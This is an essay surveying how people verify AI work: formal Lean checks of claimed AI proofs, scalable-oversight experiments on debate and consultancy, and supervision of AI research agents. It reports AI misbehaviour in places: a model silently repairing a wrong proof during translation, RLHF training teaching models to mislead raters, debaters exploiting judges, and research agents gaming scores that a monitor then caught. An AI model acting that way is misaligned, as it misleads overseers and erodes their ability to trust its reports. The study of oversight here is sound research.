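In November 2026 this kind of checking worked about as well as it could. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he and the company's AI system Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. According to *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026), there was no paper. Alpöge posted a four-page note and released the proof itself only as 17 million lines of Lean code.

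The next day, the people who maintain Lean and Mathlib, its library of mathematics, declared the proof correct. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) sets out what they had to establish:

| Question | How they answered it |
|---|---|
| Is the formal statement really the Riemann hypothesis? | It was already in Mathlib, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it |
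| Does the code compile? | Dozens of people compiled it and got the same exported proof |
| Does the code prove that statement? | Two independent tools compared the statements and found them identical |
| Is the proof valid? | Lean's kernel and several other checkers accepted it |

They ran the checkers on an exported copy of the proof that could not execute any code, in case the original files contained malicious code. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports that Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, also confirmed that the main theorems used only Lean's three standard axioms. This matters because a proof that adds its own axiom can prove almost anything.

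Only the first question required an understanding of the Riemann hypothesis, and experts had answered it before Alpöge's proof existed, so neither he nor Claude could have chosen a convenient version of the statement. Alpöge said he was presenting a complete argument before he had mastered much of the mathematics around it, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

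The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November. Its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years after that, and general acceptance by mathematicians. These rules suit proofs that people check by reading. The formal check has removed most of the doubt about whether the theorem is true, but other mathematicians still have to work out why it is true.

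### Two proofs of the same theorem?

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), published on 8 September, announced a proof that a smooth flow can develop a singularity, a point at which the speed becomes infinite, in finite time. About 10,000 AI agents had worked on the problem for 88 hours. OpenAI released a written proof and a Lean version.

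Mint's *What is Navier-Stokes problem?* notes that OpenAI claims to have proved statements C and D of the Clay Institute's formulation, which allow a smooth outside force to act on the fluid. Proving them does not show that a fluid with no outside force acting on it can develop a singularity.

Mathematicians who looked at the 166-page paper found it close to unreadable, but few thought it was wrong. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University told NPR (*AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)*, 2026) that the consensus was based on the Lean code having compiled.

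If an AI translates a paper's proof into Lean and the result compiles, that is a good reason to believe the theorem but a weak reason to believe the paper's proof. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) show why in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*. They gave ChatGPT a true statement, that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is −1 or more, with a wrong proof that factorised the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)². When *x* is 0, the factorised version equals −1, but the original expression equals 1. They asked ChatGPT to translate this proof into Lean. It used the correct factors, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), and returned a valid proof. A user who saw it compile could have concluded that the original proof was right.

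They found similar mismatches in OpenAI's work. One lemma in the paper bounds the size of a function using four extra derivatives of another function, while the closest Lean version needs five, which makes it a weaker result. Elsewhere the Lean code proves a different bound by a different method. These differences don't matter to someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true, but they could matter a great deal to a mathematician who builds on the paper's four-derivative bound, because the Lean code doesn't prove it.

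Bastounis and colleagues want the written proof to go through ordinary peer review, but they do not claim that it is wrong. They also argue that no computer program can always translate mathematical prose faithfully. That argument concerns the hardest possible cases, so we can infer little from it about how often translation fails in practice. Hansen thinks that the Lean code does contain a solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs.

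### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an internal model. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they form 372 families of related results and come from an evaluation in which the company gave the model roughly 4,000 problems. About 42% of the main results have Lean proofs, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). If each family has one main result, about 156 main results have a Lean proof and about 216 do not. OpenAI calls the manuscripts raw research data and acknowledges that some of the results without Lean proofs could be wrong.

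Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reported that OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts within a day of releasing them. One contained a sign error that invalidated its central argument, and the other two relied on it. OpenAI also revised 14 more. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* repeats the company's claim that an internal audit found the flaws, while Infobae credits outside experts.

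Alex Townsend of Cornell University was not surprised that one error had spread to several manuscripts and thought OpenAI should have released the Lean-verified work first, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty manuscripts in number theory, his field. Only seven seemed relevant to him, and only one had a Lean proof.

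Reading the rest is slow. In ACS's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), Melissa Lee of Monash University describes a senior colleague who found one of his favourite problems on the list but could not understand the paper. She also asked ChatGPT about the release, and it called at least one of the high-profile results a hallucination. ChatGPT may not have been able to follow the proof either, so its answer doesn't show that the result is wrong.

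By late November, nobody had confirmed the October proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry. The number theorist Dongryul Kim said that the result had simplified his own work, but that he did not know whether anyone understood the proof, according to 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), which relays a Financial Times report. If the proof is wrong, any work that depends on it will have to change.

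Sutherland expects most of the manuscripts to be right or fixable, but he thinks some of those without Lean proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones. He also wants OpenAI to publish the problems the model failed to solve, which would help readers judge the unverified results. If the model solved 350 of the 4,000 problems and wrote a convincing but wrong proof for 5% of the others, there would be about 180 wrong proofs, roughly a third of all the proofs that looked convincing. These numbers are invented, and OpenAI did its own checking before the release. But without knowing how often the model writes convincing but wrong proofs and how OpenAI chose what to publish, an outsider can't estimate how many of the remaining results are wrong.

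Expert mathematicians make mistakes too. In June 2026 the research group Epoch AI released a corrected version of FrontierMath, a set of problems written by professional mathematicians to test AI systems, which addressed errors in 42% of the problems. (The share of OpenAI's results with Lean proofs is also 42%, by coincidence.) Because most of the problems are secret, far fewer people had examined them than would examine a well-known theorem. Still, expert authorship clearly did not keep errors out, so it would be unfair to expect unverified AI mathematics to be perfect.

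OpenAI went back to referees for its next big claim. In late October it said its model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe subatomic particles, has a sound mathematical basis. Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI is withholding the 1,147-page proof until a committee of five physicists is convinced it is correct. Outsiders can't check the proof yet, so they have even less evidence to judge it by than the editor of Hales's proof had.

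### Whether a correct proof matters

Choosing a worthwhile problem is still a separate job. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* describes how dozens of Claude agents formalised Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days and 13 million lines of Lean. Buzzard, who has a five-year grant to lead the same task, compiled and checked the code himself. He accepted the proof but said mathematicians learned nothing new about mathematics from it, since they had known for decades that the theorem was true.

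Lean doesn't check who had an idea first either. OpenAI said there had been no progress on the main result of ten problems for at least a decade before its model solved them in August. But experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting solutions used ideas from recent papers without citing them properly. A supervisor who relied on the Lean proofs would have been right about the theorems but might have overestimated how much the model had contributed.

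Ana Caraiani of Imperial College London calls the Riemann proof in many ways a victory for human mathematics, because it builds on structures that people created. She argues that mathematicians need to know why a statement is true, not just that it is true. Knowing that a theorem is true may be enough for someone who only wants to use it, but an unreadable proof is much less useful to someone deciding what to study next.

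### Research that has no formal proof

A formal proof can establish only what follows from definitions and axioms. This covers most of pure mathematics, much of theoretical computer science, and some questions about software. De Moura reports that an AI system rewrote the compression program zlib in Lean and proved the new code correct for every possible input.

For software, though, "correct" means that the program meets its specification. A proof that MCAS met Boeing's requirements would not have prevented the 737 MAX crashes, because those requirements allowed MCAS to push the nose down in response to a single faulty sensor.

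Experimental science has no counterpart to a formal proof. Lean could have checked the algebra in Jan Hendrik Schön's papers, but not whether he had taken the measurements he reported. In medicine, a proof assistant can confirm that a statistical test is valid if doctors assigned the patients at random, but someone still has to find out whether they did. Much of the research on AI systems is also experimental. Finding out whether a new training method makes a model more honest requires measurements and agreement on what counts as honesty. A researcher could prove that a program computes an honesty score as intended, even if the score measures something other than honesty.

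## Experiments with lay judges and AI answers

Most answers from an AI system come without a formal proof. A lay person deciding whether to believe one can question the system, look things up, or listen to a second system argue the other side. Since 2022 researchers have tested how well these methods work. The wider problem, which they call scalable oversight, is how people can supervise AI systems that outperform them at the task.

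The researchers already know the right answers, so they can count how often people accept wrong work and reject right work.

### Sandwiching

The researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed the basic design, called sandwiching, in 2021. It requires a model that is better at the task than non-experts but worse than experts. The non-experts try to get reliable work out of the model without any help from experts, including anything experts have written. The experts only grade the result.

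Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, explain the idea with Cotra's example of medical advice. A language model has absorbed more medical research than any one doctor, but also debunked studies and uninformed social media posts. The test is whether people without medical training can get it to give only sound advice, without consulting a doctor or a textbook. If a method keeps passing tests like this, people have some reason to trust the method later, when no expert knows enough to grade the model.

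Bowman and colleagues then ran the first trial in a simplified form, with answer keys instead of experts. Participants could talk to the model but not retrain it. Some questions came from MMLU, a collection of practice exam questions for school, university and professional students. Others came from QuALITY, a set of questions about short stories of about 5,000 words. A story takes 15 to 30 minutes to read, but participants had five minutes. Every question had four options, so guessing would score 25%.

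| | Exam questions (MMLU) | Timed stories (QuALITY) |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model alone, with the best prompting | 66% | 67% |
| People with the model | 75% | 77% |
| Combined vote of four people with the model | 78% | 86% |
| Experts, or readers with no time limit (published estimates) | 90% | 94% |

People and the model together did better than either alone, though not as well as experts. But the figures come from just four people on each task. The researchers had hired five and left out the best performer on each task, because that person had beaten the model without help (84% on the exams and 89% on the stories). The experiment needed participants who did worse than the model on their own, but leaving these two out also removed the people the model was least likely to help. Participants also saw the right answer after each question, which a real supervisor would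 not.

Participants developed sensible ways to question the model. Some asked it for individual facts before asking for its answer, so that its conclusion would not sway them. Others turned each option into a separate true-or-false question, restarted the conversation each time, and looked for inconsistencies. For questions about the stories, participants asked the model for a quotation and then searched for it in the text.

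However, the model also made them overconfident. On the exam questions, their average confidence rose from 54% to 80%, slightly above their accuracy. When the combined vote gave an answer 99% confidence, that answer was right only 81% of the time.

### Checking the model or deferring to it

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalysed the data and found that participants were less likely to get an exam question right if they had exchanged more than one round of messages with the model. They suspect that people mostly answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer to the rest. (Harder questions may also have led to longer conversations.)

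A rough calculation shows that this strategy could produce the whole gain. Someone who knows the answers to 43% of four-option questions and guesses the rest will score about 57%, as the unaided participants did. The model also scored 57% when asked directly, without special prompting. If it did equally well on the questions people didn't know, they would score 43% + 57% × 57%, or about 75%, without checking any of its answers. The participants with the model scored 75%. They may have caught some of its mistakes, but the calculation can explain their score even if they caught none. The strategy also no longer beats the model alone once the model can correctly answer every question the supervisor can.

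Recchia and colleagues therefore chose questions that lay people would find difficult, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Each of 192 people answered four two-option questions, discussed them with an AI model, and answered again. The researchers picked the questions so that the model's answer was right on exactly three of the four.

Participants scored 55% at first, barely better than guessing, and 71% after talking to the model. They would have scored 75% by always accepting its original answer.

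The participants had some ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Each had one question on which the model was wrong, and 72 of the 192 got that question right. Given the overall score of 71%, they must have rejected about 18% of the model's right answers. So for every 100 questions, they corrected about 9 wrong answers and changed about 13 right answers to wrong ones, because the model was right far more often than it was wrong. If they had set aside the answers they doubted instead of switching to the other option, about 80% of the answers they kept would have been right. A supervisor like this is more useful for deciding which answers need another look than for replacing them.

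The figure of 72 slightly overstates how well the participants did, since in 20 of those conversations the model argued for the right answer this time. In 40 others, people caught the model contradicting itself, pieced the answer together from several questions, or both. A model that made consistent mistakes would be harder to catch.

In a second study, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions each over several weeks. For each question, they read an answer from GPT-4, which was again right 75% of the time, and then spent about 20 minutes researching online. Half of them also received a list of AI-written questions to look into. The group with the list scored 73%, and the group without it scored 74%. Experts thought only about 40% of the suggested questions were likely to be useful.

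Participants became more confident in GPT-4's answer after their research, even when it was wrong. This also happened among those who could earn $15 for each correct answer. It looks like confirmation bias, the habit of favouring evidence for what one already believes. The initial belief may have come from automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Ten other people researched the same questions without seeing any AI answer and also scored 73%. Two of them beat all 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers, but two others did very badly. Ten people are too few to show that working without the AI's answer is better.

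### Where the web stops helping

Twenty minutes of research helped a lot on those questions, but research helps much less on GPQA, a set of 448 questions that specialists in biology, physics and chemistry wrote so that people could not simply look up the answers. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that highly skilled people from outside the field got 34% right, even though they spent an average of more than 30 minutes on each question with unrestricted access to the web. Specialists who had or were working towards a doctorate in the field got 65%.

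With four options per question, someone who guessed whenever they didn't know the answer would need to know 12% of the answers to score 34%, and 53% to score 65%. General intelligence and access to a search engine made up very little of that difference.

### Debate and consultancy

If lay people can't check an answer themselves, a second AI system might find the flaws for them. In debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two equally capable systems argue for opposite answers and a less expert judge picks the winner. Its proponents hope that lying convincingly is harder than exposing a lie, which would give the honest side an advantage.

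To measure what the opponent adds, researchers compare debate with consultancy, in which the judge hears a single adviser. The adviser has to argue for the right answer in half the cases and the wrong answer in the other half, so a judge who always believes the adviser will score 50%. This setup is deliberately harsh, because a real AI adviser usually gives its best answer.

The first results were discouraging. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) asked people questions about stories from the QuALITY dataset and showed them one argument for the right answer and one for a wrong answer. The arguments did not make them more accurate. The team then paid professional writers to add rebuttals. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), judges who read the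 arguments and rebuttals chose correctly 72% of the time, compared with 75% for judges who read neither. The difference could be due to chance.

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) reported a much better result with questions from the same collection. Its 19 debaters and judges came mostly from New York University's debating team. The debaters could read the whole story, but the judge saw only their arguments and short quotations that the software marked as genuine. The judge could ask questions and decided when to stop, losing a little of their score for each extra round.

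Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after a consultancy, and the debates were about a third shorter. The comparison is imperfect because the team started the debates in February 2023 and didn't add consultancy until June. But the judges' mistakes also suggest an advantage for debate. The honest debater had missed an important argument or piece of evidence in 46% of the mistakes after debates, and better debaters would do this less often. In 52% of the mistakes after consultancies, the consultant had obscured the relevant evidence, which better consultants would do more often. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, debate was no better than consultancy, perhaps because GPT-4 was not yet good enough at arguing or deceiving.

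Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, also hid the text, and had 21 people judge AI debaters. Accuracy varied less between judges after debates than after consultancies, mainly because judges differed widely in how well they coped with a consultant arguing for the wrong answer. According to Recchia and colleagues' summary, judges also agreed more often with stronger consultants and so became less accurate. More persuasive debaters, however, made judges more accurate. Persuasiveness therefore seems to mislead judges mainly when no equally persuasive opponent argues the other side.

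### What the judge can see

These results probably differ mainly because of how much of the story the judges could see. Parrish's judges had up to five minutes with it, and even those who read no arguments saw the quotations. They could get about three quarters of the questions right on their own. Michael's judges had never seen the story and usually began by giving each answer close to a 50% chance of being right, so they had much more to learn. The debaters competed to show them the most relevant lines, and judges don't need special expertise to accept that a genuine quotation is in the story.

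The two studies also used different baselines. Parrish compared debate with a person reading the text, while Michael compared it with an adviser who was wrong half the time, which is an easier baseline to beat.

Hiding the text makes debate resemble the High Court case about Horizon, where the opposing experts could point the judge to Fujitsu's records. Debate with a hidden text is a worse model of a lay person reading a physics argument, who can see every word but can't follow it. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reviews later work without a hidden text, in which debate did not consistently beat a judge who simply answered the question. One 2026 study found that debate helped only when the debaters were better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

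### Debates about contested claims

Outside experiments, judges often have opinions before the debate starts. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 people to judge claims about COVID-19. Half of them held mainstream views on the disease and half were sceptical of those views. The AI advisers had scientific sources to cite, and the judges could question them over three rounds. Each format had 448 sessions:

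| Judges | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream views | 64% | 71% | 63% | 56% |
| Sceptical views | 62% | 69% | 59% | 64% |
| All | 63% | 70% | 61% | 60% |

Debate helped both groups by about seven percentage points, but among the sceptics the difference between debate and consultancy could be due to chance. When a single consultant argued for a false answer to people who had started out right, they were still right afterwards only 49% of the time.

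Carro and colleagues tested debate without a hidden text. They wrote questions on ten scientific and technological subjects that most people know little about, such as supersonic aircraft and mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters. Each participant judged one case, and about half began with a false belief about the general subject.

Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after debate and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% after consultancy. The improvement from debate was statistically significant, but it started from below the 50% expected by chance. The percentages imply that about 92 people judged the debates. With so few judges, a final score of 57.6% is compatible with a true rate from about 48% to 68%, so they may have ended up no better than chance. With groups of this size, the gap between the final scores for debate and consultancy could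 also be due to chance. The study is good evidence that debate corrects some mistaken beliefs, but not that a lay person can rely on the verdict.

Judges' confidence was a better guide to their accuracy here than in Bowman's trial. In a larger group that included people who later discussed the debates together, judges were right 61% of the time overall. They were at least 85% confident in 28% of their judgments, and 75% of those were right. A supervisor could act on the confident judgments and send the rest elsewhere.

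Combining several judges' votes, with more weight for confident ones, raised accuracy from 46% before the debate to 65% afterwards. Letting judges also discuss the debate did not raise accuracy further. AI judges gained much less from debate than people did, partly because some already had little room to improve. GPT-5.2 rose from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that could be due to chance.

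These questions all have one right answer and a short list of options. Even for such questions, it is unclear whether debate works better than believing a good model. Recchia and colleagues wrote in 2025 that they knew of no published test in which human judges did better with any oversight method than with a modern frontier model that gave and defended its own answer. Neither the COVID-19 debates nor Carro's experiment provides such a test, because both compared debate with an adviser whose side the researchers had assigned.

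### Training a model on people's approval

The models in these trials were not trained on the judges' verdicts, but AI companies do use such verdicts for training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers, and training makes the model more likely to produce answers like the ones they rated highly. If the raters can't tell true answers from false ones, the model learns to give answers that sound true, whether or not they are.

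Jiaxin Wen and colleagues found in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) that people accepted a model's wrong answers more often after it was trained on human approval. This can happen without anyone instructing the model to mislead people, because such training rewards a convincing mistake as much as a right answer.

This matters for every calculation that treats a supervisor's ability as fixed. In the earlier example, a supervisor raises accuracy from 90% to about 95% by rejecting 60% of wrong work and 20% of right work. If training the AI on this supervisor's approval makes its mistakes so convincing that the supervisor rejects only 20% of them, the accepted work is 90% right, the same as with no supervisor. The supervisor also has no easy way to notice, since more of the work now looks good.

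One response is to train models against an opponent. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, trained models to debate copies of themselves. For comparison, they trained other models as consultants and showed the judge one consultant's case for each answer. With a single round of arguments, both formats look the same to the judge, who reads one case for each side, but the judge was still more accurate with the models trained to debate. This suggests that competing taught those models to argue in a way that helped the judge, although the judge was itself an AI model.

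Later experiments with AI judges have had mixed results. Carro and colleagues report that in one 2026 study, training by debate improved accuracy in mathematics, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses. In another, debate training reduced cheating on the training objective compared with ordinary training on AI feedback. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes a 2025 comparison of oversight in four games, including debate. Debate worked best for a given gap in ability, but every method failed more often as the supervised system became stronger.

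### When the experts fall behind

Sandwiching needs experts who are better than the model. When GPQA came out, GPT-4 answered 39% of its hardest questions correctly. The best models now score above 90% on those questions, while the specialists scored 65% on the full set, or 74% after discounting mistakes they recognised afterwards. Researchers can still use GPQA's existing answer key. But if they write new questions of this difficulty, the specialists who check the answers may make more mistakes than the model, so researchers could no longer assume that the specialist is right when the two disagree.

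Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, suggest a way to use specialists who can't answer the whole question. A cardiologist may not know what is wrong with a patient but may be able to say that it isn't heart disease. The method works like this:

1. Each question has *K* possible answers, each belonging to a different specialist's field.
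2. The researchers pick one of the specialists at random and ask whether the answer lies in that specialist's field.
3. If the specialist says no, the researchers record that option as ruled out.
4. They count how often the model avoids the ruled-out option.

A model that is right never chooses a correctly ruled-out option. A model that is wrong has chosen one of the *K* − 1 wrong options, so it hits the ruled-out one with probability 1/(*K* − 1). If *q* is the share of questions on which the model avoids the ruled-out option, its accuracy is therefore

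*A* = (*K* − 1)*q* − (*K* − 2)

For example, if there are four options and the model avoids the ruled-out one 90% of the time, its accuracy is 3 × 0.9 − 2, or 70%. This calculation doesn't require anyone to know the right answers.

Each "no" carries less information than a full answer, so researchers need more of them. To estimate an accuracy of 70% as precisely as with 100 full answers, they would need about 386 ruled-out options. The method estimated a model's accuracy on a set of medical abstracts at 69%, compared with 70% from ordinary answers. Its estimate was further off for sorting Japanese financial reports into 16 industries, at 11% compared with 19% from ordinary answers. Yin and colleagues also used these estimates to choose between designs for AI agents, and the chosen designs beat several hand-built ones.

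No specialists took part in these experiments. The researchers generated the ruled-out options from existing answer keys, so they tested the arithmetic but not whether real specialists can reliably rule out wrong answers. If specialists wrongly ruled out the right answer in 5% of cases, regardless of how the model answered, the model that is actually right 70% of the time would appear to be right only 61% of the time.

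The method also assumes that the right answer is on the list and that some specialist would recognise it as their own. It measures how often a model is right overall, so a supervisor judging one particular answer learns much less from it. If a specialist has ruled out the model's answer, the supervisor knows to reject it, but otherwise the answer may still be wrong.

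## Researchers supervising AI research agents

The experiments with lay judges used questions whose answers the researchers already knew, but someone supervising a research agent has no known answers to check its work against. The agent returns code, logs, results and its own summary of them, and the supervisor has to decide what to believe and what to try next. At AI companies, most supervisors are specialists, but agents produce work faster than anyone can read it, and supervisors could not have done some of that work themselves.

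### What the companies report about themselves

Anthropic says that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, and that by August Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) quotes the company's definition of leading: the AI completes most of a task from a high-level request, while a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the output. The definition does not require the person to understand what they approve. The figures are self-reported, and Anthropic used its own models to rate the work.

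According to *Atria Dawn* (2026), a paper about building a language model of that name, OpenAI found that people had intervened at least once in more than half of its own agents' successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. Bodkin and colleagues point out that people can intervene without understanding the work. Reading the code and finding the mistake counts as an intervention, but so does seeing an error message and telling the agent to try again.

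### Who decides what

The Atria Dawn team, whose contact addresses are at Fudan University in China, recorded how its own members worked with agents. It analysed 769 tasks from 56 participants, who used AI in almost all of the tasks.

People made the final choice in 93.4% of decisions about goals and 85.5% of decisions about methods. But in 55.4% of decisions about methods, they chose something an AI had proposed, and they may have compared the options carefully or just approved the proposal quickly. They rejected only 1% of the agents' main outputs outright, although more than half needed substantial revision. The agents usually made the revisions themselves after a person told them what was wrong.

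When a task ran into serious difficulty, a person got it moving again 76% of the time. The person usually supplied missing information or diagnosed the problem, and took over the work in only 0.7% of cases.

Meanwhile, the typical number of agent actions per human prompt rose from 11 to 28.5 among 22 participants between 7 August and 4 September 2026. A person who wrote 40 prompts a day and took 20 seconds to check each action would have needed about two and a half hours a day to check everything at the start of that period, and more than six hours at the end. *Atria Dawn* says that one person can no longer inspect all of this closely, and warns that people may become reviewers who can only say yes. Many of its researchers also let agents act without asking permission, because waiting for approval held up long runs.

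Participants said they could not have done their part of 151 of the 455 completed tasks without AI. By this report's definition, they were non-specialist supervisors of those tasks, though some may have lacked time rather than skill. The figures come from one team's recollections of building a model it wanted to promote, so they may not describe other laboratories well.

### Ten alignment failures and a score

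Two studies in 2026 gave agents whole research problems. Anyone could tell whether an agent had made progress in one study, but it took an expert to tell in the other.

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents work on ten kinds of bad behaviour in language models, such as deception, flattery and complying with harmful requests. Their project, part of a fellowship programme at Anthropic, is a small version of the plan to hand alignment research to an AI, which Wentworth criticised.

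For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, and wrote a short paper describing it before seeing any results. Another AI system checked the code against the paper. The agent then trained a small model for about 30 minutes, received a score, and tried again.

The score came from three to five public tests of the behaviour. On each test, the researchers measured how much of the possible improvement the method had achieved:

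(score after training − score before) / (perfect score − score before)

If a model answers honestly 40% of the time before training and 70% afterwards, it has closed half the gap to 100%. The researchers combined the tests with a geometric mean, which multiplies the results together and takes a root. A method that closes 80% of the gap on two tests and none on a third has an ordinary average of 53% but a geometric mean of zero. An agent therefore couldn't do well by improving on the easy tests alone.

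Trying many methods and keeping the best one favours lucky results. So the researchers held back another test, which the agents never saw, and used it to choose among the leading methods. Using the test to pick the winner meant it was no longer a fair measure of that winner, so they ran a final audit called Petri, in which one AI system invents new situations to provoke the bad behaviour and a judge scores the worst response. In almost every comparison, the winning methods made models safer than they had been before training. They also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

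Claude Sonnet 4.6 was both auditor and judge in Petri, and Claude Opus 4.8 monitored agents running on the same model for cheating. If Claude models share a blind spot, these checks could all miss the same problem. The Opus monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agent had rerun the same method, hoping to score higher by chance. None of the winning methods came from cheating that the monitor caught.

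The researchers also rejected methods that clearly damaged a model's general abilities, but their tests were so small that a model's ability to follow instructions had to fall by roughly 11 to 13 percentage points before a method failed. It fell for all ten winning methods, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. One such drop could easily be chance, but drops in all ten probably mean the methods did real harm, even though some of them used the same starting model. Someone who knew nothing about training could have noticed this by looking at all ten results together.

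### Were the agents better than 28 researchers?

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 people who had worked on AI safety for at least a year and had published on one of the failures. Each participant had up to eight hours, and the ideas covered seven of the ten failures. Chen's team then carried out each idea and scored it in the same way.

The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, taking 6.4 hours on average. Running an agent cost about $4 an hour, while the researchers earned $150 an hour.

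The comparison favored the agents, as the paper acknowledges. The agents saw a score after every attempt and were judged on the best of about 150 attempts, while the humans submitted an idea and never saw its score. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the ability check and scored above zero. A person whose idea improved all but one of the tests would score zero and have no chance to revise the idea.

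In a second comparison, the team started 30 runs from the human ideas and let the agents choose their own direction in another 30. Both groups did about equally well. Choosing an approach is one of a supervisor's four jobs, but having people do it here seems to have added nothing. However, people had already chosen the failures, the tests and the rules, so an agent could learn from its score whether a direction was any good.

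The team also tried the method on a much stronger model. Claude Sonnet 5 made training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 and raised that version's Petri score to 65% in about 60 hours. The version Anthropic released scored 72%. But this time the agent was trying to raise the Petri score, so Petri was not an independent test.

### Two research questions without a score

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents a fuzzy task, one that has no clear criteria for success and on which competent judges may disagree. They took the central questions from two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public. One question was how to describe and control the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when a model for analysing tables is given data unlike the data it was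 built for.

Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and extra computing power, and had to write a paper good enough for the conference. The researchers who wrote the original papers had spent months on the same questions, and they graded the results from 1 to 6. They gave the paper on personas a 2 and the paper on tables a 1, both clear rejections.

The agents did all the engineering. They repaired faulty machines, ran hundreds of experiments and supplied code to reproduce every result. Nine of the eleven project members who answered a question about this beforehand expected the agents to get stuck in errors. The original authors also thought the agents' first ideas were reasonable and similar to their own.

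They objected to what the agents did next. The agent working on tables tried a few signals that might reveal unfamiliar data, found none that worked, and concluded that no such signal existed. Viet Nguyen, one of the original authors, called this "a huge leap". In the other paper, David Africa thought the agent had picked the personality traits by hand without a good reason and had chosen its methods after seeing the results. He noticed that its hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one". Both papers would have passed a test of whether the code ran or the numbers could be reproduced, but the experts saw that the experiments were too small to support the conclusions, and that the conclusions added little to earlier research.

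AI reviewers had noticed many of the same faults. The agents' own reviewer read about fifteen drafts and never recommended accepting one. It had objected that six failed signals do not show that every signal would fail. But it listed fatal problems like this one alongside minor ones, and the agents responded by adding caveats. They also gave too much weight to a more lenient outside AI reviewer. All the papers were bad, as in the trials of peer review with planted errors, so nobody knows whether these AI reviewers would have recognised a good one.

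A lay supervisor could have noticed some of the problems. One agent planned to explore for 42 hours but settled on a method after five. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent, and both papers exceeded the conference's page limit. The supervisor could have sent the agents back to work, but that probably wouldn't have been enough, because the researchers did give them an extra day and the papers still failed.

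Two papers are a small sample. The graders knew they were reading AI-written work, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the project's leaders are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. The team repeated one task with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw similar failures, but could not use Anthropic's strongest model.

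Claude Opus 4.8 did the work in both this study and the study of alignment failures, so the different outcomes probably have more to do with the tasks than with the model. The standards also differed, since improving on an untrained model is easier than writing a paper that a leading conference would accept. But agents with a trustworthy score could discard a bad idea within an hour. Agents without one needed someone to tell them which criticism mattered, and in these two cases that person had to be an expert.

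Outsiders who want to check such work often lack the records to do so. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 automated research systems. Developers had released the code for 83% of them, but the random seeds or logs needed to reproduce a run for only 38%.

### More code for each comment

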